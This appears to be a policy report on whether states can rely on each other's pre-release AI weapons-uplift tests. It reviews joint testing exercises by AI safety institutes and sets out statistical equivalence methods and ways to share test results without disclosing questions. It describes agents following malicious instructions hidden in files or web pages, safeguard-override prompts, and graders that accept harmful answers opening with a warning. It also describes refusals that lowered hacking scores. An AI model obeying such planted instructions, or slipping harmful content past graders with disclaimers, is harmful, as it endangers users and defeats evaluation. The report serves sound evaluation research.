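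Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The results were mostly promises of further talks. Bessent said the two agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but there were no details of their content, timing or application, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for human control over the technology.

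None of these accounts mentions an exchange of testing practices. Officials may have discussed it without announcing it, or left it for later meetings. The White House had not released its own summary by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The next opportunity is probably in December, when the two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

An exchange could start with methods that are public, such as the two NIST drafts and the Shanghai laboratory's reports. Extending it to the American thresholds would be harder, since Washington is unlikely to give a rival figures that it withholds from its own public. Bessent said after the summit that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that America's technological lead was the best defence. The two sides could still compare methods despite such distrust, but neither is likely to accept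 the other's clearance of a model.

The two governments would also have to confirm that they mean the same thing by pre-release testing. The compulsory Chinese assessment mainly checks whether a chatbot refuses banned content, while the American framework is voluntary and appears to measure hacking ability. Officials could exchange best practices for both and still have no test in common. A more useful first step would be for each side to describe one weapons test it already runs, including the threat model, the baseline and the version of the AI model tested, without sharing the test questions.

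## What institutes learned from testing the same models together

In three exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, several institutes in the Network tested the same models and compared their methods. None of the exercises measured weapons uplift, and the organisers were more interested in the methods than in the models. But the exercises are the best public evidence of how much scores can vary when competent institutes test the same model.

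| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore and Britain, with reruns by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, the EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea | Four main models, unnamed | Data leakage, fraud and hacking by AI agents |

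### The pilot

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) recounts. Their experts met every week and kept a record of the settings they chose. These were the results on two public benchmarks, in per cent, with the settings that differed on the reading test:

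| | United States | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging |
| Reading score (SQuAD 2.0) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Worked examples in the reading prompt | None | None | Four |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions | Prescriptive | Basic | Basic |

The gap on the mathematics test came from unintended technical differences. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to the way their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, the model's apparent error rate in Singapore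 fell from one question in ten to about one in 26.

Debugging could not remove the difference in scores on the reading test, because the institutes had deliberately tried different prompts. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompt, and the model scored 9.4 points higher in its test than in the British one. The two institutes' margins of error were 0.3 and 0.4 points, presumably because they covered chance variation with a single prompt but not the effect of choosing a different one. If 80 had been the threshold for flagging a model, the American institute would have flagged this one and the other two institutes would have cleared it, each with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

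The Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so nobody can tell from these scores which change mattered more. The institutes found that reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies was more informative. State B could ask State A to report its scores this way.

Singapore AISI acknowledges that both benchmarks were probably too easy for the model. The institutes' close agreement on mathematics after debugging is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on a harder test, where scores have more room to differ.

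### Pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Around the same time, the American and British institutes tested two commercial models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their joint reports, from November and December 2024, covered biological, cyber and software abilities, so they were more relevant to weapons than anything the Network has done.

Each institute ran its own tests. For hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges, while the British one used both public and private challenges. For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about research tasks, and gave the models bioinformatics tools. The reports compared each new model with earlier ones, but presented the two institutes' results side by side without comparing them.

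That division of work covers more ground before a release date, but it provides little evidence about whether the institutes' tests are equivalent. If one institute had ranked o1 above Claude and the other had ranked it below, readers could not have told whether the tasks, the elicitation or chance caused the disagreement. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the reports now matter mainly as a precedent for sharing access to a model before release.

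### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. The main part tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language, covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override the safeguards. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and staff from the members' institutes then graded the answers too.

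On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Average results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones, but there were large gaps in some categories. For attempts to override the safeguards, at least one model's share of acceptable answers fell to around 50 per cent in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other. A state therefore cannot assume that an English test always overstates or always understates a model's safety in its own language.

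The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. The most common disagreement arose when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In a weapons test, a grader with this weakness could pass dangerous instructions because they opened with a disclaimer.

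Some disagreements came from differences in law. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers according to the legal and cultural context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer could therefore fail in one country and be acceptable in another, even if the graders agreed about what it contained.

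The exercise also had a hacking strand, summarised in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, ten times each in English and Korean, or 800 attempts in all. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The members had learned from the pilot to fix the prompts in advance, which saved time when interpreting the results. The summary gives no scores by language, so outsiders cannot see how much translation affected the results.

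Britain ran every attempt in that strand, so the results could not show differences between laboratories. Australia and Japan did rerun the Mandarin and Japanese safeguard tests with a slightly different technical set-up, but the Network's summary does not report how their scores compared with Singapore's.

### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The Network published its third exercise, which tested AI agents, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, not including the United States.

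In the strand on leakage and fraud, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, or could easily carry out the task unsafely. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent. The first agent's rate ranged from 33 to 57 per cent across the languages. These figures come from a single run per language, in which two percentage points equal about three tasks.

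The Farsi results illustrate how a weak model can look safe. The better agent passed 47.4 per cent of tasks in Farsi and 57.1 per cent in English. But when the user was innocent and the danger came from a hidden instruction, both agents did better in Farsi. The Canadian staff who analysed the results believe the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, because they often failed to operate the tools at all. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents' command of the language improves. Similarly, if a model gives novices little help with weapons in a language it handles badly, a state should not expect the same result from the next version.

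In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one automated judge disagreed with the human graders in about 23 per cent of cases on average, and another in about 28 per cent. Disagreement in 23 per cent of cases could shift a pass rate by 23 percentage points if every disagreement went the same way, or not at all if they cancelled out. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. If state A tested in English and state B in Mandarin with the same judge, part of any difference between their results could come from the judge.

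The human graders also disagreed at times because they interpreted some tasks differently. For example, they differed on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions before the test begins.

#### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

In the hacking strand, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began with the same baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings.

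| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Cybench in place of Intercode | Fell from about 68 to 11 per cent for Model E, and from 57 to 8 for Model F |
| Two alternative prompts | Fell by 1 to 6 points on Intercode, with no significant effect overall |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no gain |
| One tool removed | Small fall, because the models found workarounds |
| More randomness in the model's choices (temperature) | Fell for one model only |

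The choice of benchmark therefore mattered far more than any setting tested, so A and B have good reason to match their tasks before they argue about prompts. However, the tests covered few settings, including only two alternative prompts.

The token-limit result already looks dated. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit barely helped, because the model tended to repeat the same failed plans. For models released since November 2025, UK AISI has found that much larger token limits raise success rates. So a setting that made little difference in one joint exercise can matter a great deal a year later.

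Relying on summaries of joint tests is risky, as the findings on temperature show. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues find that Model E did worse as temperature rose while Model F was largely unaffected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the swapped version, so a state that had only the summary would probably have adjusted the wrong model. The detailed analysis is probably the correct one, because several parts of it agree and it explains that other settings limited Model F's randomness.

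The way institutes combine repeated attempts could also have changed the scores considerably. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49 per cent of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did so on 57 per cent. An institute that required only one success in ten attempts would have counted all of these tasks as solved.

Some failures had nothing to do with the models' ability. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults do not explain every failure. But institutes that use the same faulty benchmark will have the same errors in their results.

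### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Joining an exercise does not show that an institute could carry out the whole test itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the documented role of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading answers to designing tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of its running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests, but others had designed them.

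Adan and colleagues caution that Kenya's role does not settle whether it could have repeated the evaluation independently, which matters to a state considering recognition. Writing good tasks is evidence that an institute understands a threat, and running a model shows that it can operate the equipment, but neither establishes that its staff could produce a reliable finding alone. An institute with Kenya's experience would still be well placed to question another state's tasks, even if it lacked the resources to rerun them.

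### Work since the third exercise

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by late November 2026. Its members met in Seoul in July and agreed to work next on best practice for common problems, especially in testing agents, according to AISI. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have continued joint testing on a smaller scale. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they tested whether agents would leak sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, when nobody was attacking them. The third exercise had suggested that agents have difficulty avoiding such leaks.

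The British and American institutes' main shared publication of 2026 is *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to analysing test logs, the records of what a model wrote, which tools it called and what happened. It reports no joint test. Most of its 20 authors are from UK AISI and only one works at the American institute, so the paper is better evidence of shared expertise than of an agreed protocol between the two governments.

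The seven steps are to state the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build an automated scanner, check the scanner against human judgement, and analyse the results. Dubois and colleagues illustrate them with a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench in 400 attempts. When they read some transcripts, they found that the model had refused key steps, sometimes calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they designed a scanner that sorts each attempt into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to try.

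If A sent only a score, B could not tell refusals from sincere failures. A could send B the number of attempts in each category without sending the transcripts. B would still have to trust the scanner, so Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of its labels, including those for attempts it did not flag.

### What the exercises imply for weapons tests

No published exercise appears to have compared two states' weapons-uplift protocols. In Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members named chemical and biological capabilities among the fields where joint work matters most, but the three exercises tested neither and included no uplift trial or threshold. The hacking strands came closest but did not compare the models with a baseline.

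Some of these lessons should also apply to the automated parts of a weapons assessment. Faulty software, tight limits on the length of a model's answers and lenient automated graders can distort a score whether the questions concern school mathematics or nerve agents. An institute that wants another state to accept its work has good reason to check for all three.

The sizes of the score gaps in the pilot do not carry over to weapons tests. The 9.4 points between the American and British reading scores may overstate how far two weapons tests would diverge, because the institutes varied their prompts on purpose, whereas in a real assessment each would try to get the highest score it could. But weapons tests also have sources of disagreement that the pilot lacked, since everyone in the pilot used the same public questions and a model that anyone could download. In weapons tests, two institutes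 might write their own secret questions, get different access from the developer, recruit different novices and choose different baselines.

Agreement on a public benchmark is also weaker evidence that two institutes' tests are equivalent than it seems, because the model may have seen the questions in training, which could raise both institutes' scores. The same two institutes might get different results on secret weapons questions.

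In the pilot, Singapore's staff had no reason to suspect a mistake in their first mathematics score until they compared it with the American and British scores. States that rely on each other's findings could still catch such mistakes by occasionally testing the same model separately and exchanging logs only after each has finalized its own result.

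## Testing statistically whether two protocols agree

When two states test the same model separately, their results will almost never match exactly, so State B needs a rule for how much disagreement with State A it can accept. The lack of a significant difference between the two results is not enough to show that the protocols are equivalent, because small trials often miss large differences.

A non-significant result means only that the data would be unsurprising if the true difference were zero, and they might be just as unsurprising if it were 15 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

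Drug researchers had the same problem when they compared generic medicines with the originals. They usually tested for a difference and, if the result was not significant, checked that the study had at least an estimated 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this method could reject a drug because the evidence was more precise. Suppose a difference of up to 20 units is acceptable and two studies each measure a difference of 10. In the first, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 6 units, so the difference is not significant and the drug passes. In the second, the standard error is 2 units, so the difference is significant and the drug fails, even though this study is much stronger evidence that the true difference is below 20.

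### The margin and the two tests

In an equivalence test, assessors presume that the protocols differ by at least the equivalence margin, the largest difference B is willing to ignore. They declare equivalence only if the data contradict that presumption. B has to fix the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one that gives the answer it wants.

The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Let D be the uplift that A's protocol measures minus the uplift that B's protocol measures on the same model. Let SE be the standard error of D, and δ the margin. The protocols pass if

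(D + δ) / SE ≥ 1.645 and (D − δ) / SE ≤ −1.645.

The left-hand test rules out A's protocol reading lower than B's by δ or more, and the right-hand test rules out its reading higher by that much. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5 per cent, though small samples need a somewhat larger figure. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for D lies between −δ and +δ.

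Suppose that A's protocol finds an uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 5, and B's finds 4 points with a standard error of 4. The difference, D, is 6 points, and its standard error is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. The 90 per cent interval is 6 ± 1.645 × 6.4, which runs from about −4.5 to 16.5. Because this interval includes zero but also extends beyond a margin of 10 points, B can't conclude either that the protocols disagree or that they agree.

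These two trials could not have shown equivalence, whatever their results. With a standard error of 6.4, the interval extends 10.5 points on each side of D, so it would cross a margin of 10 even if both protocols had measured identical uplift. The states could have calculated this before recruiting participants.

Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, which look like this with a margin of 10 points:

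| Difference (90% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (−4 to 6) | No | Yes | Equivalent |
| 5 (2 to 8) | Yes | Yes | Equivalent, with a small real difference |
| 20 (14 to 26) | Yes | No | Not equivalent |
| 6 (−4.5 to 16.5) | No | No | Undetermined |

An undetermined result does not count against A's protocol. As Schuirmann points out, a further study might still establish equivalence.

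### Setting the margin

Schuirmann leaves the choice of margin to experts in the subject, not to statisticians. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, requires a new justification of the margin for each trial because no rule covers every clinical situation.

For weapons uplift, the margin should depend on B's threshold. Suppose B flags a model at 20 points and sets a margin of 10. A might measure 11 points for a model that B's own protocol would put at 20. B could therefore accept A's clearances only when A measured 10 points or less, and test the other models itself. If B's threshold were 10 points, the same margin would be useless, because even if A measured zero, B might measure close to 10.

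AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, though they don't always justify their margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* compares eight similar models using a margin of 5 points, chosen because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses a margin of 10 points without documenting a practical reason for it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

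Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing the margin set it at the smallest effect they have the resources to study reliably. This may suit a psychology experiment, but in weapons testing it would give the widest margin to the states with the smallest trials.

### How many people a direct comparison needs

Comparing two uplift trials involves four groups of people, one with the model and one without it in each state. If the protocols truly agree, the number needed in each group is about

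n = V × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ².

V is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the four groups, where p is each group's success rate. The figure 1.282 gives the trials an 80 per cent chance of passing. If 20 per cent succeed in every group, V is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.64. With a margin of 10 points (0.10), n is about 550 people per group, so the two states need about 2,200 in all. That is about 14 times as many as took part in the Boston laboratory trial and four times as many as in Amazon's study.

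The number of people needed rises quickly if the states want a tighter margin or if their protocols differ slightly. A margin of 5 points would require about 8,800 people. If the margin is 10 points and the true difference is 5, the protocols are still equivalent by B's standard, but the states would need about 6,300 people for the same chance of showing it.

The precision of a finished trial also limits what a later one can show. If A's result has a standard error of 5 points, the interval for D will extend at least 8.2 points on each side of the estimate, however many people B recruits.

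Automated tests can have too few repeats in the same way. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two methods of training an image model, each run twice. The methods had failed an equivalence test, but Knopov and Shvai estimate that with so few runs they had only about a 3 per cent chance of passing. Even if the methods were identical, each would have needed 12 runs for an 80 per cent chance.

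Very hard tasks can make equivalence look easy to prove, even with small trials. Suppose both states got the Boston results, in which about 6 per cent of people finished the core tasks. With about 75 people per group in each trial, the 90 per cent interval for D would run from roughly −9 to 9 points, inside a margin of 10. The protocols would pass because nearly everyone failed, which leaves little room for the uplifts to differ.

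A state whose threshold is a ratio also needs a margin for ratios. If a model raises success from 2 to 8 per cent in A's trial and from 2 to 3 per cent in B's, the uplifts differ by only 5 percentage points, but the success rate quadruples in A's trial and rises by half in B's.

### Running both protocols on the same reference models

Few states could recruit 2,200 people just to compare two protocols. A cheaper design is for each state to test the same set of reference models with its own protocol. The states analyse the difference between their two scores for each model, which removes most of the variation caused by differences in the models' capabilities.

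The savings are largest for automated tests. Running eight models on 100 tasks ten times each would cost a state about $80,000 at UK AISI's average of about $10 an attempt. Human trials would remain expensive, so the states might run them on only one or two of the models, much as a bridging study repeats part of a foreign drug trial. Agreement on the automated tests would not show that the states' human trials agreed.

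The Network did not design its joint exercises as equivalence tests. These invented scores, in per cent, show what such a test could look like:

| Reference model | A's score | B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 4 | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| 5 | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| 6 | 44 | 38 | 6 |
| 7 | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| 8 | 60 | 56 | 4 |

The average difference is 4 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.6 to 5.4, well inside a margin of 10. A's protocol scores every model higher than B's does, a systematic bias that B can correct by subtracting 4 points from A's scores. The differences also vary randomly around the average by about 2 points, which no fixed correction can remove.

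Two protocols can agree on average while disagreeing widely on individual models. Suppose A had scored four of the models 12 points higher than B and the other four 12 points lower. The average difference would be zero, and its interval would run from about −8.6 to 8.6. The protocols would pass with a margin of 10, even though they disagreed by more than that on every model.

B therefore also needs a prediction interval, the range in which the difference for the next model will probably fall. For the scores in the table, the 95 per cent prediction interval is about −1 to 9 points. For the models whose scores differ by 12 points in either direction, it is about −32 to 32 points. This interval matters more than the average difference because B will rely on A's test of the next model.

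Singh found similar cancellation in real results. Across 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the share of questions that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the difference in total score. The totals were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models had answered different questions correctly.

If both states can use the same questions, they can pair the results question by question. Singh estimates that this cuts the number of questions needed to about a quarter, from roughly 7,700 to 1,900 for a margin of 2 points. Both figures are too low for the 80 per cent chance of passing that Singh intends, because Singh's formula uses 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.28. Pairing reduces the number of questions by the same proportion under either formula.

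Knopov and Shvai show that if one method happens to suit a particular test set, repeating the test on that set neither reduces the bias nor reveals it. If A's prompts suit the shared questions unusually well, for example, 100 runs per model would only measure a misleading gap more precisely. The states would need several different question sets to discover the problem.

### Reporting a degree of equivalence

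National measurement institutes, which maintain the standards for units such as the kilogram, already compare their work by circulating the same objects or instruments. *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the rules for these comparisons and doesn't require every institute to use the same conditions. Each result's degree of equivalence is the institute's deviation from an agreed reference value, together with the uncertainty of that deviation at 95 per cent confidence.

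CCT (2026), the international committee on temperature measurement, also defines the degree of equivalence between two institutes as the difference between their results, with its uncertainty. Calculating it requires no reference value. In the first worked example, the difference would be 6 points with an uncertainty of 12.5. If A and B published both numbers instead of only a pass or a fail, a third state could apply its own margin.

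Two institutes can both agree with a reference value without agreeing with each other. If institute A's result is 8 points above the reference value and institute B's is 8 points below it, both are within 10 points of it, but they are 16 points apart.

Temperature comparisons also show why the states need not know how dangerous a reference model is. In many of these comparisons, each institute calibrates a thermometer against its own fixed temperature points and sends it to one laboratory, which compares all the thermometers. The true resistance of any one thermometer hardly matters, because it is only used to compare the institutes' temperature scales. A reference model could likewise reveal the difference between A's protocol and B's, but it would not reveal a danger that both protocols miss.

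The measurement institutes have useful rules against adjusting results after the fact. If a laboratory's result looks anomalous, the coordinating institute invites it to check for numerical errors, without revealing the size or direction of the anomaly. The laboratory cannot withdraw a poor result unless the cause lay outside its own performance, such as a fault in the travelling instrument. In the 2024 pilot, open exchange exposed Singapore's mathematics error and was a good way to learn, but in a formal test of equivalence it could let an institute adjust its settings until its score matched.

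Other states can join the comparison through an institute that has already taken part. Suppose A's results are 4 points higher than B's, with an uncertainty of 3, and B's are 2 points higher than those of a third state, C, with an uncertainty of 4. A's results are then 6 points higher than C's, with an uncertainty of 5 if the errors are independent. BIPM recommends at least two linking institutes, which would also make it easier to notice a mistake by one of them.

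### Comparing findings as well as scores

Similar scores can lead to opposite findings. In the table of eight models, the two states would agree on every model at a threshold of 35 per cent. At 40 per cent, A would flag model 6 and B would clear it. The states should therefore count how often their findings agree.

Such counts are weak evidence unless they cover many models. If two protocols agree on ten models out of ten, B can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that they agree on more than about 74 per cent of models. Protocols that agreed on 74 per cent of models would have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To show agreement above 95 per cent with the same confidence, the protocols would have to agree on 59 models out of 59, or 92 out of 93. These figures hold only if the models are a random sample of those the states will test later,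 which is unlikely.

High agreement can also be weak evidence of equivalence if both states clear almost every model. Two institutes that each flagged one model in 20 at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time. B should therefore check separately how many of the models flagged by its own protocol are also flagged by A's. If B flags five models and A flags all five, B can be confident only that A would catch more than about 55 per cent of such models. Scores contain more information than findings, so B should use scores for the main test and findings as a check.

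### A tighter limit on wrongly clearing a model

The margin can differ by direction. If A's protocol gives lower scores than B's, B may accept a clearance for a model that its own protocol would flag. If A's gives higher scores, B may restrict a safe model. Since clearing a dangerous model usually does more damage than restricting a safe one, B might allow A's scores to be up to 10 points higher than its own but only 3 points lower.

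In the table, A's protocol gives scores between 2.6 and 5.4 points higher than B's, so it passes. B's protocol would fail under the same limits, because its scores may be as much as 5.4 points lower than A's. B could then recognize A's findings, but A could not recognize B's unless it added 4 points to B's scores.

B can also demand stronger evidence that A's protocol does not read dangerously low. EMA uses a one-sided confidence level of 97.5 per cent when a company wants to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one. In the first worked example, B can be 95 per cent confident that A's protocol reads no more than 4.5 points lower than its own. At 97.5 per cent confidence, that bound rises to 6.5 points. If B's limit were 5 points, A would pass at 95 per cent and fail at 97.5 per cent.

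A state that only wants to rely on clearances can drop the test for readings that are too high. With a margin of 10 points, this reduces the number of people needed per group from about 550 to 400, or to 500 at the stricter confidence level. With a margin of 5 points, B would need about 1,600 people per group even at the lower confidence level.

### Choosing the reference models

Almost any two protocols will agree about a model that fails every task or one that solves them all. Most reference models should therefore be near the threshold, where a plausible difference between the protocols could change the finding. A few should be far above and below it, to check that both protocols classify them correctly. The states can use a quick automated test to find suitable models, but they should fix the list before either runs its full protocol, so that they can't drop models on which the protocols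 disagree.

Open-weight models are the most practical choice, because each state can store a fixed copy. If too few of them are near the threshold, the states could vary the help a model receives, for example by testing it with and without a search tool. But eight such versions of one model are weaker evidence than eight models from different developers, since the versions probably share weaknesses.

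### How long a result lasts

A comparison applies only to the protocol versions and the range of models that the states tested. BIPM's rules call for institutes to repeat comparisons often enough to maintain equivalence, but they allow up to 18 months for circulating an instrument and normally about three years for the results. AI institutes would need to move much faster. Hong and colleagues likewise conclude from the Boston trial that biosecurity policy needs continuous testing, because a judgement based on current models will not stay valid.

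Even a small change to a protocol can make it no longer equivalent to another. When Singh changed the rule for extracting one model's final answers on a mathematics test, the score rose from 23 to 57 per cent, although the model's text was the same. After a change to prompts or tools, an institute should run the reference models again. If only the grading has changed, it can rescore the stored answers, which takes little effort. If recruitment or the baseline has changed, it needs to collect new human data.

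Two equivalent protocols can also stop agreeing when new models appear, even if neither protocol changes. If A allows a much larger token budget than B, for example, their scores might match on older models but diverge on newer ones, which gain more from long attempts. If a new model scores above every reference model, B should not assume that the earlier comparison applies to it.

Nobody knows how long two AI protocols will keep agreeing, so any expiry date for a finding of agreement is partly a guess. Six months seems more prudent than a year, with an earlier end if either protocol changes or a new model falls outside the tested range. The states could extend the comparison with little extra work by adding each new model that both of them test and replacing the oldest reference models a few at a time.

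They would also need a rule for disagreements that appear before the expiry date. Under BIPM's rules, the laboratory's regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan for correcting a discrepancy. If the problem remains six months after it was detected, the organisation must ask for the laboratory's affected claims to be greyed out in the public database until the laboratory regains approval. B could similarly suspend its acceptance of A's findings but still use A's measurements as evidence.

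## Judging equivalence without disclosing test material

State A can help State B judge A's protocol without showing B any test questions, but B then has to take more on trust. The Network's members met in San Diego in 2025 and could not settle how much evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question. Canada's federal industry department, ISED, offered an answer in its July 2026 post *What information should AI evaluators share?*

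### What institutes keep secret, and from whom

A has at least five kinds of material to protect:

| Material | Harm if it spreads | Who should not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions, answers and transcripts | They can serve as instructions | People who might carry out an attack |
| Any unpublished question | Models train on it and later scores mislead | Developers |
| Elicitation methods | They show how to get dangerous help from a model | Attackers |
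| Model weights and code | Rivals copy the model, or attackers remove its safeguards | Other states and companies, and often the testers |
| Intelligence behind a threat model | It exposes a source or an investigation | Almost everyone, including B |

B is a threat in only some of these rows. B's own scientists can probably work out how to make most of the agents in A's questions, so letting a few of them read the questions adds little danger. The danger is that someone could steal extra copies from B's computers. But A may want to hide from B how it learned that a particular group had bought laboratory equipment, since that could expose an informant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves full threat models for trusted recipients and keeps threat models for the gravest threats mostly private. A can still tell B that its test assumed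 one person with some college biology, without explaining why.

Answers are usually more hazardous than questions. A question about a failed experiment reveals little, but the scoring guide contains an expert-checked solution, and a transcript may explain that solution to a beginner step by step.

Contamination affects harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators can plant a marker in a published question set to detect whether a model trained on it, but ISED warns that any public information is hard to keep out of training data. Withholding a few questions doesn't help much either, because developers can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large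 share of the questions.

Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum suggests that evaluators might publish the hours they spent and the general techniques they used, such as giving the model tools, and share the details only with trusted recipients.

Institutes also depend on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies with no legal duty to share information may stop sharing it if an institute mishandles their secrets.

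### What A can offer instead

A could use any of these methods, alone or together:

| Method | What A provides | What B learns | What it proves | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | Methods, metadata, invented examples | Which threats A tests, and how | Nothing beyond A's word | A publishes examples that are better than its real questions |
| Tiers of recipients | More detail for selected readers | Full threat models and methods | Nothing beyond A's word | A leaves out awkward details |
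| Harmless substitute task | A task that both states may see | How A recruits, elicits and grades | The states agree on that task | A takes special care with it |
| Reference models | Scores only | How far apart the protocols read | The protocols agree on those models | A copies B's scores |
| Reviewers | Questions, shown to a few people | The reviewers' opinion | The questions fit A's description | A shows a better set than it uses |
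| Commitments | Digital fingerprints | Nothing about the content | Nobody changed the questions later | A commits to bad questions |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted questions | Scores | The agreed program ran | Someone attacks the chip or its owner colludes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof for each answer | The question and the answer | A particular model gave that answer | The developer submits a weaker model |

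### Published protocols and tiers

ISED treats openness as the default. It says evaluators should at least publish a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, evaluators should describe how they wrote and validated them, and add metadata and possibly invented examples.

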